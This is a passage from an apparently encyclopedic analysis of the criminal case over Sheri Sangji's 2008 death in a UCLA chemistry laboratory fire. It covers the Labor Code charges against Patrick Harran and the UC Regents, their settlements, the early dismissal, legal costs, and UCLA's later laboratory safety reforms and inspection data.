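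He also investigated the drums of solvent that Ding and Chen had moved out of the laboratory on the evening of the fire, on Harran's instructions. Ding said that a fire marshal had told him not to go back in, but that he did because Harran asked him to, using his own key before a locksmith changed the locks. Chen said nobody had told him to stay out. Chris Lutton, the deputy fire marshal at the scene, said he had told Harran not to remove anything. Harran later conceded to a fire marshal, "We shouldn't have touched anything."

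Monforton (2012), writing on a public health blog, argued from the episode that every workplace death should be treated as a possible crime until all the inquiries are over. But UCLA's police had concluded that no crime had taken place, and Baudendistel, who had a copy of their report, did not recommend a charge over the drums either. He believed the two men had moved the drums before Lutton secured the room.

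The drums are more useful as evidence of what Harran knew. Wheatley had complained about excess solvent in October, and Harran's remark that the drums "just looked bad" suggests he realized the storage was still a problem. But the drums had nothing to do with how Sangji was burned, and the Labor Code requires a link between the violation and the death.

### What the Labor Code required prosecutors to prove

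Section 6425(a) of the California Labor Code makes it a crime to willfully violate a safety standard if the violation causes a worker's death or lasting injury (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 6425*). The legislature last amended the section in 2011, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 6425*.

The section covers employers and any employee "having direction, management, control, or custody" of a workplace or of another employee, so a salaried supervisor can be guilty of the same crime as the company. California had used this power before. Ellen Widess, the head of Cal/OSHA, told the Center for Public Integrity that the state had put "owners of companies, supervisors, foremen in jail". *Business owner and job foreman each go to jail for worker's death*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes one such case in San Francisco.

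The idea of prosecuting a scientist was not entirely new to the University of California either. In a policy based on a 1991 letter from the university's lawyers about a different statute, UC San Diego warns managers that they risk felony prosecution if they fail to act on a serious concealed hazard. The policy expressly includes principal investigators among these managers.

Harran easily fits the description in section 6425, because he had hired Sangji and confirmed to Cal/OSHA in January 2009 that he was her direct supervisor for the reaction. The Regents fit it as her employer. California's constitution gives them considerable independence from the legislature, but Baudendistel cites court decisions holding that workplace safety rules still apply to them.

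It is much less clear that the section would cover a safety officer. According to Peck, his inspectors could only make recommendations, so they did not obviously control a laboratory. Prosecutors charged none of the safety office's staff, whose lack of authority may have protected them from this law.

Harran could argue that he was an employee and could not violate a rule that bound only his employer. Section 3203 begins with what "every employer" must do, and the training rule also describes an employer's duties. But section 6425's coverage of supervisors would have little effect if they could never violate such rules. The clothing rule does not raise this problem, because its text does not specify who must ensure that people dress properly.

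#### Willfulness

Section 6425 uses the Penal Code's definition of "willfully", which LegalFina's *Section § 6423*, a plain-language guide, summarizes as implying an intentional act. Under section 7 of the Penal Code, a person acts willfully if he is willing to do the act or to leave it undone, even if he does not intend to break the law or injure anyone. So prosecutors did not have to show that Harran wanted Sangji to come to harm.

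Prosecutors had to show more than carelessness, and most of the case against Harran was about things he had failed to do. In *People v. Garcia* (2001), which concerned a sex offender who had not registered with the police, the California Supreme Court held that a person willfully fails to perform a duty only if he actually knows of it. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to workplace rules. If it applies to them, Harran's understanding of the rule on lab coats matters a great deal.

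Wheatley's report and Harran's own admissions about his staff gave prosecutors good evidence that Harran knew about the missing coats. The Center for Public Integrity reported that he also told a UCLA fire marshal he had "never explicitly" asked his senior researchers to make sure junior staff wore protective equipment.

Some evidence also supported Harran. Roberts and Ding both said he had told them when they arrived to get a coat from the department's stockroom. Wheatley conceded that UCLA had no firm rule on coats, which made it easier for Harran to say that he knew of no duty to enforce their use.

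UCLA's chancellor, Gene Block, offered another defense in a June 2009 letter to Naveen Sangji. Block wrote that Harran was not in the laboratory that day and so had no opportunity to remind Sheri to put on her coat. This isn't convincing, because a supervisor who relies on reminders should expect people to go without coats when he is away, as Harran knew from his laboratory in Texas.

The failure to train Sangji is harder to call willful. The worst evidence against Harran is his own statement that, because UCLA's safety class was not open to her, her training "would be provided by me", which shows that he had accepted the duty. But he also said he had assumed that Hurley would show her the transfer, and that he often asked senior researchers how junior people were doing and had heard of no trouble in her case. If that is true, he mistakenly believed she had been taught properly, which is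 different from being willing to leave her untaught.

This looks more like negligence, for which California has a lesser offense. Under *Labor Code section 6423*, as published by Public.Law, a supervisor who knowingly or negligently violates a serious safety standard commits a misdemeanor, even if no one dies. The legislature evidently meant the felony for conduct worse than a careless assumption.

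Harran could defend the failure to correct hazards by citing the safety officer's agreement to wait until the laboratory had moved. That agreement makes it hard to call the delay willful, at least for solvent storage.

#### The link to the death

The coroner gave the cause of death as the aftereffects of thermal burns. Under section 6425, prosecutors had to show that the violation itself caused Sangji's death, not just that she died from the fire.

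That is easiest to show for training, because Sangji's needle was too short and her syringe too full, and good instruction would probably have corrected both. But the evidence that the training violation was willful is thin.

In his report, Baudendistel argues that a cotton lab coat would have been "wholly insufficient" for what Sangji was doing and that she needed fire-resistant clothing. He cites a 2005 handling guide in which another manufacturer, FMC Lithium, called for flame-retardant clothing. If he is right, the missing cotton coat did not cause her death, and the violation that mattered was the lack of a fire-resistant one.

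Harran said he believed that cotton was enough, and he had some reason to. The label on the bottle called only for "suitable protective clothing". The part of the safety data sheet that Baudendistel quotes lists gloves, goggles and a respirator, but not a coat. Gibson, the head of the safety office, said UCLA had no specific requirements for that experiment at the time. Prosecutors could show that Harran knew people were working without ordinary coats, and they could argue that a fire-resistant coat might have saved Sangji, but it was harder to prove both knowledge and causation for the same type of coat.

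The charge was therefore much less straightforward than Baudendistel's conclusion suggests. The prosecution could still have won, because a jury might well have decided that even a cotton coat would have kept enough of the liquid off Sangji's sweatshirt to save her life.

#### The penalties

For an individual, the section allows up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $100,000, or both. A court can instead impose 16 months, two years or three years in state prison, or a fine of up to $250,000. Organizations face higher fines. The Los Angeles Times' *Felony charges filed against UC and a UCLA chemistry professor* puts the maximum at $1.5 million per count, and LegalFina lists fines of up to $3.5 million for repeated violations.

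On three counts, Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison and the university up to $4.5 million in fines. (Harran's maximum was less than three full three-year terms because California shortens the later terms when a judge orders sentences to run one after another.) The maximum fine for a single count was about 47 times the fine UCLA had paid in 2009. The change was greater for Harran, since Cal/OSHA's citations had cost him nothing.

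### The complaint of December 2011

Los Angeles prosecutors charged Harran and the Regents with three felony counts each on 27 December 2011, two years after Baudendistel finished his report. The prosecutors alleged that both had willfully failed to correct unsafe conditions in time, require suitable clothing and provide chemical safety training.

These were the subjects of the three serious citations from May 2009. The prosecutors did not bring a charge over the missing training records, presumably because the lack of records could hardly have caused Sangji's death.

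The original complaint certainly charged Harran with three felonies. On the day of the filing, Elston (2011), in *Felony Charges against Prof. Patrick Harran and UCLA*, told a chemical safety mailing list that there were "three felonies", and newspapers reported the same number. Some later accounts give four, including Kemsley (2018) in *Charges dropped against UCLA chemistry professor Patrick Harran*. Most likely, prosecutors added a count against Harran as the case went on.

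The complaint did not include the manslaughter charge that Baudendistel had recommended, and news reports at the time gave no reason. Prosecutors could have filed both charges, since a case under section 6425 of the Labor Code can be combined with charges under other criminal statutes, according to LegalFina. They may have thought manslaughter too difficult to prove. They would have had to show that Harran's negligence was gross enough to be criminal, whereas the Labor Code offense was written for deaths like Sangji's and applied to the Regents as directly as to Harran.

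Prosecutors had three years to bring the case, and the Daily Bruin (2012) reported that they filed two days before the deadline. That count starts from the day of the fire. Since the offense requires a death, they could perhaps have argued that the three years began when Sangji died, on 16 January 2009. But the complaint dated the crime to "on or about December 29th, 2008", and filing before the anniversary of the fire avoided any dispute about the start date. The deadline explains when they filed, but not why the decision had taken two years.

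People who worked in laboratory safety thought these were the first criminal charges over an accident in an American academic laboratory. Russ Phifer, a former head of the American Chemical Society's safety division, told the Los Angeles Times that he had found only one other criminal case, from a commercial laboratory in the 1980s.

UCLA called the charges "outrageous" and "appalling". Kevin Reed, its vice chancellor for legal affairs, described the fire as "an unfathomable tragedy" and said, "It was not a crime." After Baudendistel's report came out, Reed repeated the university's view that Sangji was a trained chemist who had chosen not to use the protective equipment available to her.

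The university also objected that the charges contradicted Cal/OSHA's first investigation, which had found no willful violations. Block had made the same point to Naveen Sangji in 2009. It was a fair point, since the same agency had investigated the same accident, but it was weakened by the difference in evidence. By the end of 2009 Baudendistel had sworn testimony from Roberts about lab coats and from Hurley about training, which the engineer who wrote the May citations did not have.

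Sangji's family had thought the 2009 fine far too small, and Naveen Sangji told the Center for Public Integrity that she was relieved when Baudendistel recommended felony charges. She called the complaint "the first step toward any kind of justice" and hoped for a trial so that the family could speak in court. She wanted Harran to go to prison, and compared him to a drunk driver who had killed someone. The comparison isn't exact, because a drunk driver does the dangerous thing himself, but section 6425 is meant to make supervisors answer for dangers that other people face.

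Harran was out of town when prosecutors obtained a warrant for his arrest, and O'Brien said Harran would surrender when he returned. According to Monforton (2012), the authorities withdrew the warrant on 3 January 2012 after a brief court appearance. The arraignment, at which the defendants would formally answer the charges, was set for 2 February.

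## The court case and the two settlements, 2012 to 2018

The Daily Bruin reported in January 2012 that Harran would plead not guilty, but by the end of July the court had postponed his arraignment five times. When he appeared on 11 April, the judge released him on his own recognizance (a promise to return, without bail) and moved the arraignment to 7 June, according to KPCC's *Judge rules UCLA chemistry professor will stand trial in lab death*.

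The fifth postponement gave the judge time to consider a defense motion against Brian Baudendistel, whose report was the basis for the charges. Harran's lawyers claimed that Baudendistel's fingerprints matched those of a teenager who had pleaded no contest to murder in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death* (2012), Baudendistel told the newspaper that this was a case of mistaken identity. Cal/OSHA replied that the claim had nothing to do with how Sangji died or with the evidence its investigators had collected.

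Even if the claim had been true, it could not have done much harm to the report's best evidence, the transcribed testimony of UCLA's own staff, given with a UCLA lawyer in the room. It would have mattered more for the interviews that survive only as Baudendistel's summaries. Scientific American's *Facing felony charges in lab death of Sheri Sangji, UCLA settles* also points out that if one false statement makes a person unreliable on everything, the same reasoning could hurt Harran, who had called a 23-year-old with a bachelor's degree an experienced chemist.

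### The Regents settle

On 27 July 2012 the district attorney dropped all three charges against the Regents. In return, the Regents promised a laboratory safety program across the University of California's campuses and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. The scholarship was for environmental law students at UC Berkeley's law school, which had offered her a place.

The Regents settled without pleading guilty to anything, though several newspapers called the agreement a plea deal. They did "acknowledge and accept responsibility for the conditions under which the laboratory was operated" on the day of the fire, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents strike deal in lab death case*.

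The two sides interpreted that sentence differently. Naveen Sangji said that UCLA and the Regents had "finally admitted that they wronged Sheri terribly". Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, said that the death "never should have been charged as a crime". Both readings are possible because the Regents accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory without saying that they broke the law or caused her death.

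The safety program addressed the confusion over lab coats by requiring people to wear one when working with or next to hazardous chemicals, biological materials or unsealed radioactive materials. Principal investigators also had to complete safety training before they could run a laboratory or supervise anyone at UCLA. The university had not required this of Harran.

The agreement ran for four years. Joan Lichterman, the health and safety director of Sangji's union, welcomed the training rule but asked, "Why only four years and not in perpetuity?" Learning Boosters' *UCLA* (2014) reprints the Center for Public Integrity article that quotes her. Her objection is reasonable, since the hazards would continue after 2016. Prosecutors had also dropped the charges against the university at the start, so they apparently had less leverage over it during those years than they later had over Harran.

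Prosecutors did not explain why they had settled with the Regents and not with Harran. Reed said only that the two were "different types of cases" and that the charges against Harran were an injustice. One likely reason is that the Regents could offer new rules for thousands of laboratories, while Harran could change only his own laboratory. Harran also had more to lose from a conviction because he, unlike the university, could be sent to prison.

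### The preliminary hearing

Judge Lisa Lench held a preliminary hearing in November and December 2012 to decide whether prosecutors had enough evidence to try Harran on felony charges. The hearing lasted six days, according to a safety notice by lawyers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville.

When the testimony ended, Harran's lawyer, Thomas O'Brien, asked to make his arguments in writing because the facts were "voluminous" and the case was a new use of California labor law. *Labor law practitioner on #SheriSangji* (Chemjobber, 2012) quotes this request under a headline giving a labor lawyer's view, "Not rare for employer to face charges". Both points are fair, since California had prosecuted employers and foremen over workers' deaths before, but nobody knew of an earlier case against a professor.

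Harran's lawyers asked Lench to dismiss the charges or reduce them to misdemeanors. They argued that a senior researcher had trained Sangji adequately, that the university was her employer, and that UCLA had never told Harran what the labor code required of him. They also argued for leniency, citing his research on cancer and obesity and saying the charges had already punished him by damaging his reputation and threatening his funding.

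Prosecutors replied that there was no evidence that anyone had trained Sangji to handle the chemicals that burned her, and that proper training would have saved her life. They accused Harran of a "roll the dice" attitude to safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA professor to stand trial in death of assistant in lab fire* (2013). Their claim about training was too strong, because two of her colleagues had told Baudendistel that Paul Hurley, the senior postdoctoral researcher, helped her with the October reaction. Prosecutors had a better case that the training was bad and that Harran had never checked it.

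O'Brien also argued that Harran did not know he had a legal duty to train Sangji and could face criminal penalties if he did not. According to KPCC, O'Brien said nobody should be held criminally responsible without knowing what the law requires. A defendant's ignorance of the penalty is not usually a defense. Not knowing about the duty itself could have helped Harran, but he had told Baudendistel that he was to train Sangji himself.

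Both sides agreed that the practices in Harran's laboratory were common. O'Brien said that the laboratory was run much like others, which for the defense showed that Harran had behaved like an ordinary professor. Craig Hum, the deputy district attorney, saw this as a reason to prosecute Harran, saying that a prosecution would deter practices that "go on in a lot of different laboratories".

On 26 April 2013 Lench refused to dismiss the case and ordered Harran to stand trial. She said neither the case nor the alleged crime was "run of the mill". KPCC reported that both sides expected an appeal whatever the outcome, because the case raised so many unsettled questions. UCLA's chancellor, Gene Block, said the university's support for Harran was "unwavering".

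### Whether a professor is an employer

The case then went to Judge George Lomeli for trial. By August 2013 Harran faced four counts instead of three. His lawyers later listed the four regulatory provisions behind the charges. Two were parts of section 3383, the rule on clothing and body protection, so the extra count probably came from splitting the clothing charge in two.

On 26 August Lomeli denied three defense motions, according to *Judge denies three Harran defense motions* (Stuart, 2013), a post to a chemical safety mailing list. The defense had requested a Franks hearing, at which it could challenge the truthfulness of investigator Baudendistel's sworn statements. It had also filed a demurrer, arguing that the charges would not amount to a crime even if the alleged facts were true. In the third motion, it asked Lomeli to dismiss the case for lack of probable cause.

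He denied all three and also rejected an argument that prosecutors had filed too late. He said he was not convinced that Sangji had been trained properly. But prosecutors only had to establish a "strong suspicion" that Harran had committed the offenses, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so neither his ruling nor Lench's was a finding that Harran was guilty.

The most important argument was about who had employed Sangji. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Criminal case in fatal UCLA lab fire advances* (2013), John O'Kane, another of Harran's lawyers, said, "This accident did not happen at Harran Laboratories Inc. It happened at UCLA's laboratory." He argued that her contract was with the university and that the rules cited in the charges applied only to employers.

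Lomeli concluded that Harran was "an employer, period," because Harran could recruit, interview and hire his own staff. He added that even if this were wrong, prosecutors could charge Harran under the labor laws as a "supervisorial employee," according to a local news report quoted in Chemjobber's *Well, that was quick* (2013).

The first ground is weaker because the university paid Sangji, Cal/OSHA had fined only the university, and prosecutors had charged the Regents as her employer. Many managers choose their staff without becoming their employers. The second ground fits the text of section 6425 better, since that section covers supervisors as well as employers.

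The second ground did not fully answer the defense, because Harran's lawyers could accept that the section covered supervisors and still argue that he had not violated any rule that applied to him. On 24 October 2013 they took this argument to the California Court of Appeal in a petition for a writ, an order that would have stopped the prosecution before trial.

According to a January 2014 post by Kemsley, reprinted by Learning Boosters, the lawyers argued in the petition that none of the rules in the charges mentions supervisors, while other Cal/OSHA regulations do. They inferred that the regulator names supervisors when it wants to make them legally responsible, and otherwise leaves the employer to divide the work.

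This argument is serious, because a person reading the training rule would not learn that a chemistry professor could go to prison for breaking it. But accepting it would remove most of section 6425's coverage of supervisors. The clothing and injury prevention rules apply well beyond universities, so a ruling for Harran could have helped foremen and site managers in other industries.

Lomeli had expected a trial within 60 days of a hearing on 3 October, but the petition prevented that. Kemsley reported in January that the case could not proceed until the Court of Appeal acted. The court later ordered prosecutors to respond. Paul Hastings (2014), the law firm that defended Harran, took this as a sign that the judges had questions about the prosecution's theory. The firm was on the winning side, but its interpretation is plausible up to a point. An appeal court can reject a petition without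 asking for a reply, so the order suggests that the judges thought the argument deserved one, though it does not show how they would have ruled.

### The agreement of June 2014

Harran and the prosecutors settled on 20 June 2014, before the Court of Appeal had decided his petition, which he withdrew as part of the deal. Under their deferred prosecution agreement, the four charges would stay pending for five years, and prosecutors would then ask the court to dismiss them if Harran had met his conditions. If he broke the conditions, he would stand trial.

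The draft agreement required 400 hours of community service. Lomeli doubled this to 800 hours at Naveen Sangji's request, according to Westside Today's *Prosecution Delayed for UCLA Chemistry Professor* (2014). This was the only change to the terms that the family is reported to have won. Naveen and her brother Hussain opposed the agreement itself and wanted Harran to enter a plea or go to trial.

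The main terms of the two settlements were as follows.

| | The Regents | Patrick Harran |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 July 2012 | 20 June 2014 |
| Charges | Three felony counts, dropped at once | Four felony counts, pending during the agreement |
| Guilty plea | No | No |
| Responsibility | Accepted for conditions in the laboratory | Accepted for conditions in the laboratory; acknowledged that he was Sangji's supervisor |
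| Safety | Program of training, protective equipment and compulsory lab coats | No further violations; talks on laboratory safety to new chemistry and biology students |
| Service | None reported | 800 hours in UCLA's hospital system; a summer chemistry course each year |
| Money | $500,000 for a law scholarship | $10,000 to the Grossman Burn Center |
| Term | Four years | Five years, which the judge later cut by nine months |

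The hospital service could not consist of teaching. Monforton (2014) quotes Kemsley's magazine as saying that it would include jobs such as delivering food to patients. The seven-week summer course was for South Central Scholars, a volunteer organization that helps inner-city Los Angeles students prepare for college.

Accounts differ on the safety condition. Monforton lists it as a requirement that Harran not violate the California labor code, while a UCLA statement refers to "material" health or safety violations in his laboratory. A minor fault, such as a missing record, could have breached the first version but not the second, though there is no report that an inspector found one.

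#### What Harran admitted

UCLA said that it and Harran had "agreed not to deny responsibility" for the conditions in the laboratory. Harran did not admit guilt, but the agreement went further than UCLA's statement. In the wording quoted by Akst in *Agreement Reached in Lab Fire Case*, he "acknowledges and accepts responsibility" for the conditions, almost the same words the Regents had used.

He also acknowledged that he was "the supervisor having direction, management and control" of Sangji. He had already told Cal/OSHA in 2009 that he was her direct supervisor, but the new statement used nearly the wording of section 6425. If the case had gone to trial after all, he would have found it very hard to dispute that the section covered him. He could still have argued that he had not willfully violated any rule, or that the rules bound only the university.

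In court, Harran said that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel in my laboratory" and that Sheri's death had shown everyone in academia, including him, that their approach to safety had to change. Naveen Sangji said that he had blamed everyone except himself, and that the settlement required him to make a statement. That requirement makes it difficult to judge his remorse from the speech. But in 2009, when no prosecutor required it, he had said that he underestimated how well Sheri understood the care the chemical needed.

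#### What he faced and what he bore

Harran had faced up to four and a half years in prison and a felony record. Under the agreement he served no time, was not convicted and kept his laboratory. The 800 hours came to about three hours a week over five years. The $10,000 was about 3 percent of his annual salary of $302,000 (Binder 2015, *UCLA Professor Patrick Harran Received a Lump of Coal for Christmas*).

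The contrast is a little misleading, because four and a half years was the maximum, and a judge might well have been lenient toward a professor with no reported criminal record. A felony conviction was probably a greater threat to Harran than prison. Russ Phifer, a laboratory safety specialist, said in Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* that Harran was never going to plead guilty to a felony that could cost him his grant funding. Monforton noted that Harran's laboratory had announced two new federal grants in the months around the settlement.

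He had also lived with the charges for two and a half years by then, and they continued to affect him. In late 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected him a fellow, an honor for distinguished scientists. Grens reports in *AAAS Fellowship to Chemist Repealed* that Sangji's family wrote to object, and the association reopened the decision and withdrew the honor in December. Binder quotes the association's explanation that members of the reviewing committee had recently learned of the death in Harran's laboratory. This professional penalty came eighteen months after prosecutors had agreed to let him avoid a trial.

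#### The legal fees

The university paid for Harran's defense as well as its own. In October 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported that it had spent nearly $4.5 million on legal fees for the two. That was about 140 times the fine of May 2009, and roughly the most the Regents could have been fined if a jury had convicted them on all three counts.

Binder reports that Paul Hastings received $3.1 million of the total and that Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, which represented the university, received $1.3 million. A third firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, also received fees. About 60 lawyers, paralegals and clerks billed more than 7,700 hours, and one lawyer's fees came to $792,000. Binder describes Paul Hastings as UCLA's lawyers, but the firm named Harran as its client in its own announcement. On those figures, almost 70 percent of the money went to his defense.

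Naveen Sangji criticized a public university for spending so much on the defense. There is a case for the university's decision, since employers commonly defend staff over events at work, and an innocent professor without that help might have felt forced to plead guilty. But it meant that the university bore the largest financial cost of a charge against Harran personally. Harran still faced the risk of prison, the damage to his reputation and the hours of community service.

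### Reactions to the deal

Sangji's family called the settlement "barely a slap on the wrist" in a written statement quoted in AP's *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire*. Hum called it the "best resolution possible" and said the district attorney's office had discussed it at the highest levels. He did not say publicly how far the petition had influenced the decision. The petition must have been a consideration, because the Court of Appeal could have ended the case, and prosecutors would then have had nothing to offer the family.

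Lomeli said that Harran would have "one chance to get this right", and he kept the case on his calendar to check on compliance. Harran's law firm, Paul Hastings, presented the outcome as a success, saying that defendants normally have to plead guilty or no contest before such an agreement begins and that Harran had not.

Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University, told Chemistry World that the deal was "not even a plea bargain", since the charges would disappear completely, and that he was dismayed that Harran could go on running a research group. He would have preferred a sentence such as house arrest. But Bracher assumed that Harran had committed a crime, which a trial would have had to decide. Phifer was less surprised by the outcome and thought the charges had already done some good.

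Beryl Benderly titled her column on the settlement in the journal Science "The Landmark Patrick Harran Case Ends Inconclusively". The case continued for four more years, but it still ended without resolving the legal questions.

### The early dismissal

The agreement was due to end in June 2019. At a routine hearing on 6 September 2018, O'Brien asked Lomeli to shorten it. Lomeli found that Harran had already met all the terms and dismissed the charges nine months early.

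Prosecutors objected, but their office would not explain why, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. They may have objected because the agreement required five years without a safety violation, and only four years and three months had passed. Harran could complete the hospital hours, the payment and the teaching early, and if he began the course in 2014, he had taught it for five summers by September 2018. Lomeli could reasonably have thought that the last nine months would add little, but they were part of what prosecutors had bargained for.

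The family had no chance to object. Naveen Sangji told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had informed them that an early dismissal was possible, and that she learned of it five days later. They had planned to speak at the final hearing in 2019. Lomeli had doubled Harran's hours because of what they said in 2014, so they might have influenced this decision too if they had been notified.

### What the courts left undecided

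No jury heard the case, so there was no verdict on whether Harran had willfully violated a safety rule or whether a violation had caused Sangji's death. The disputes over Hurley's instruction, the lab coats and the safety officer's advice remained unresolved. The agreement also provided for dismissal with prejudice, which prevents prosecutors from bringing the same charges again.

A verdict would not have settled whether other professors were employers under the law. A jury's decision binds only the parties, and a trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts, so Lomeli's statement that Harran was an employer is not a precedent. Only a published decision from an appeal court, either on Harran's petition or after a conviction, could have set one. By settling, Harran gave up the chance of a ruling that might have protected other PIs, and prosecutors avoided one that might have weakened their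 cases against supervisors elsewhere.

Chemjobber (2014) regretted on the day of the settlement that it did not resolve whether the PI or the institution is the employer of laboratory workers in California. A narrower question, whether a supervisor who is not the employer can commit a felony by violating a rule addressed to employers, matters at least as much. Lomeli answered yes, but the Court of Appeal never decided it. A prosecutor who charged another California professor under section 6425 could cite the Harran case to show that such a charge can survive a preliminary hearing, but the professor's lawyers could again argue that a supervisor who is not the employer cannot commit the felony this way.

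## How the safety office's leverage over professors changed

Before the fire, a UCLA safety inspector who found people working without lab coats could only report the problem, and report it again if nothing changed. By the time Harran settled in 2014, the inspector could stop the work immediately, and the office could escalate a professor's inaction as high as the vice chancellor for research. UCLA made most of these changes before prosecutors charged anyone.

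### What changed at UCLA, and when

Four events help to date the reforms: Sangji's death on 16 January 2009, Cal/OSHA's fine on 4 May 2009, the felony charges on 27 December 2011 and the Regents' agreement with the district attorney on 27 July 2012.

| | Before the fire | After the reforms | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of PIs | Train staff, choose protective equipment, write standard operating procedures | The same, plus a yearly online record of staff, rooms and hazards | Online in 2009; on the inspection checklist from 2010 |
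| Training before laboratory work | None required of PIs; new graduate students could start work before their safety class | No laboratory keys for researchers until they finish the class; a separate class for PIs | Researchers by August 2009; PIs apparently after October 2009 |
| Protective equipment | Safety staff unsure whether lab coats were compulsory | Coats compulsory; flame-resistant coats in chemistry | Campus policy after January 2009; chemistry rule about April 2010 |
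| Deadlines for correction | 30 days, by custom | At once for immediate dangers, 48 hours for serious hazards, 30 days for the rest | 48-hour and 30-day limits by August 2009 |
| Escalation | A repeat report, or an informal word with the safety director | Safety director, department chair and dean, associate vice chancellor, vice chancellor for research | Complete no earlier than July 2010 |
| Power to close a laboratory | Yes, according to the director; no enforcement authority, according to the manager | Yes, with a hearing before the safety committee to reopen | By August 2009 |
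| Reporting line | Reports to the PI, usually with a copy to the department chair | Also a faculty-led committee that advises the chancellor, and an associate vice chancellor who links the office to researchers | January 2009 and July 2010 |
| Staff | 55, about 20 of them inspectors | New inspectors with research backgrounds, several with doctorates; at least 30 inspections a month each | From 2009 |

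UCLA's chancellor, Gene Block, set up the safety committee in January 2009, according to Beck's *Tragedy at UCLA followed by requirements for protective gear* (2012). The committee's first policy made eye protection, long pants and lab coats compulsory. In July it recommended that UCLA hold principal investigators accountable for safety and supervise chemical work more in the way it already supervised radiation work. Kemsley reports that it also suggested rewarding laboratories that complied.

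By August 2009 Gibson, the head of the safety office, had told Kemsley that Chancellor Block had made the office's authority to shut down laboratories "very clear". The power may not have been new, since Gibson maintained that inspectors had it before the fire, but it now had the chancellor's public backing and a procedure for reopening laboratories. The professor had to explain himself to colleagues on the safety committee and present a plan for improvement. Gibson and colleagues don't report how many laboratories the office closed, so it is hard to judge how seriously professors took the threat.

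On 5 October 2009, more than two years before the charges, Baudendistel asked Gibson under oath about protective equipment for the experiment that had burned Sangji. Gibson replied that there had been no specific requirements at the time, but "we've changed that and so we have increased the requirements". He also confirmed that PIs did not have to take safety training, and said that numerous researchers still did not insist on protective equipment if they thought the risk was minimal.

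Cal/OSHA was not satisfied either and fined UCLA again in February 2010. Beck reports that nearly two months later, the chemistry department required all its researchers to wear blue flame-resistant coats in the laboratory at all times. Of all the reforms, this one came soonest after a regulator's action, which was against the university rather than a professor.

Fear of prosecution may still have helped before any charges were filed. Baudendistel was interviewing UCLA's safety staff by July 2009, with university lawyers in the room, so senior people knew a criminal case was possible while they were writing the new rules. But Block had started the committee months earlier, and there is no good way to separate the two influences. A slide presentation from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2013) attributes UCLA's changes to the accident, the Cal/OSHA inspections and the legal filings together.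 UCLA (2019), in a timeline of the case, shows the safety changes continuing without a break from January 2009.

Some changes came after the charges. By August 2012, the chemistry department had recently banned synthetic clothing under lab coats, and the safety office was making far more unannounced visits than it had the year before. The charges may have prompted both changes, though they extended what UCLA was already doing.

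### What the 2012 agreement added

The Regents' agreement changed less at UCLA than one might expect from a felony case. According to a Chemical & Engineering News article quoted by Chemjobber (2012), the safety program largely required the university to follow the laws it had been cited for breaking. *UC Regents's agreement with the Los Angeles County DA* (Chemjobber, 2012) reports that the agreement's statement of facts credits UCLA with an existing training and compliance program, including a safety video. Craig Merlic, who chaired the chemistry department's safety committee, told Beck that UCLA would not need any new policies.

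Neal Langerman, the safety consultant who later testified for the prosecution, thought the agreement was much more important. He predicted in a message to a chemical safety mailing list (Langerman 2012, *UC*) that compulsory training for PIs would "clearly redefine" the place of safety in their work. He and Merlic can both be right, because UCLA was already training its PIs by then, but the agreement covered every chemistry and biochemistry department in the University of California, as UC San Diego told its staff.

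Slides for University of California staff list two requirements that went beyond Cal/OSHA's rules: approving and documenting standard operating procedures, and reporting serious injuries (University of California, 2013). The slides also quote a passage of the agreement about possible debarment, loss of funding and loss of licenses, presumably as consequences of a conviction. Leaders of a research university would fear these far more than a fine, so they had a strong reason to support their safety offices.

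The agreement probably also helped safety offices because they could tell a reluctant department that the university had promised a prosecutor a fully compliant safety program. A chancellor can relax a campus policy if professors complain enough, but the text that the University of California posted lists the Regents' commitment to such a program among the district attorney's reasons for settling. The benefit to safety offices is an inference from these terms, since nobody has described such a conversation.

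University leaders used the settlement to press their campuses. A week after the agreement, the University of California's provost wrote to vice chancellors and safety directors, acknowledging UCLA's improvements and telling them that work remained (University of California, 2012). Later that month, the chancellor of UC San Diego announced three initiatives to all academics on his campus, partly to meet the settlement's requirements. The University of California also created the post of laboratory safety manager to help its ten campuses comply.

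UC Riverside's campus lawyer went further than the agreement did. In *Laboratory Safety on Campus*, Bergquist (2012) wrote to the deans and chairs of every department whose laboratories used chemicals, because accidents could happen in any discipline. He first reminded them that prosecutors had alleged "willful felony violations", then directed them to an online form for certifying the safety of their own laboratories.

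#### What remains in 2026

The agreement's four-year term ended in July 2016, but much of its program restated California's workplace safety rules, which still apply. After the agreement, the university also adopted system-wide policies on laboratory safety training and protective equipment that were not tied to its term. At UCLA, the 2020 version of Policy 811 expressly lets the head of the safety office stop work that endangers life.

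It is less certain what happened to the two additional requirements. UC San Diego's page on the agreement was still online in November 2025, but the university may have left it up after the obligations ended.

### The inspection figures

Gibson and colleagues' 2014 study is the main evidence on whether researchers obeyed the new rules. It compares UCLA's own inspection and training records from 2007 to 2012 and includes no other university. Gibson ran the safety office, Wayne was the associate vice chancellor who oversaw laboratory safety, and Schröder worked at the university's new Center for Laboratory Safety, which paid for the study. They had good reason to want the reforms to look successful, although they also report unflattering results.

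The office's inspectors used a new checklist of 91 points, 23 of which counted as serious. They had to send the PI a report by the next business day, and each month a senior officer repeated one visit by each inspector to check the results. There were more than four times as many inspections in 2012 as in 2007. According to the paper, the office did not manage to inspect every laboratory annually until 2009, although Peck and Gibson had described annual inspections as the normal practice.

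From late 2010, inspectors also made unannounced visits to check protective equipment. These visits produced the study's best data, because people had no time to put on lab coats before the inspectors arrived.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspections | 255 | 221 | 898 |
| Violations found | 124 | 52 | 67 |
| Violations per 100 inspections | 49 | 24 | 7 |

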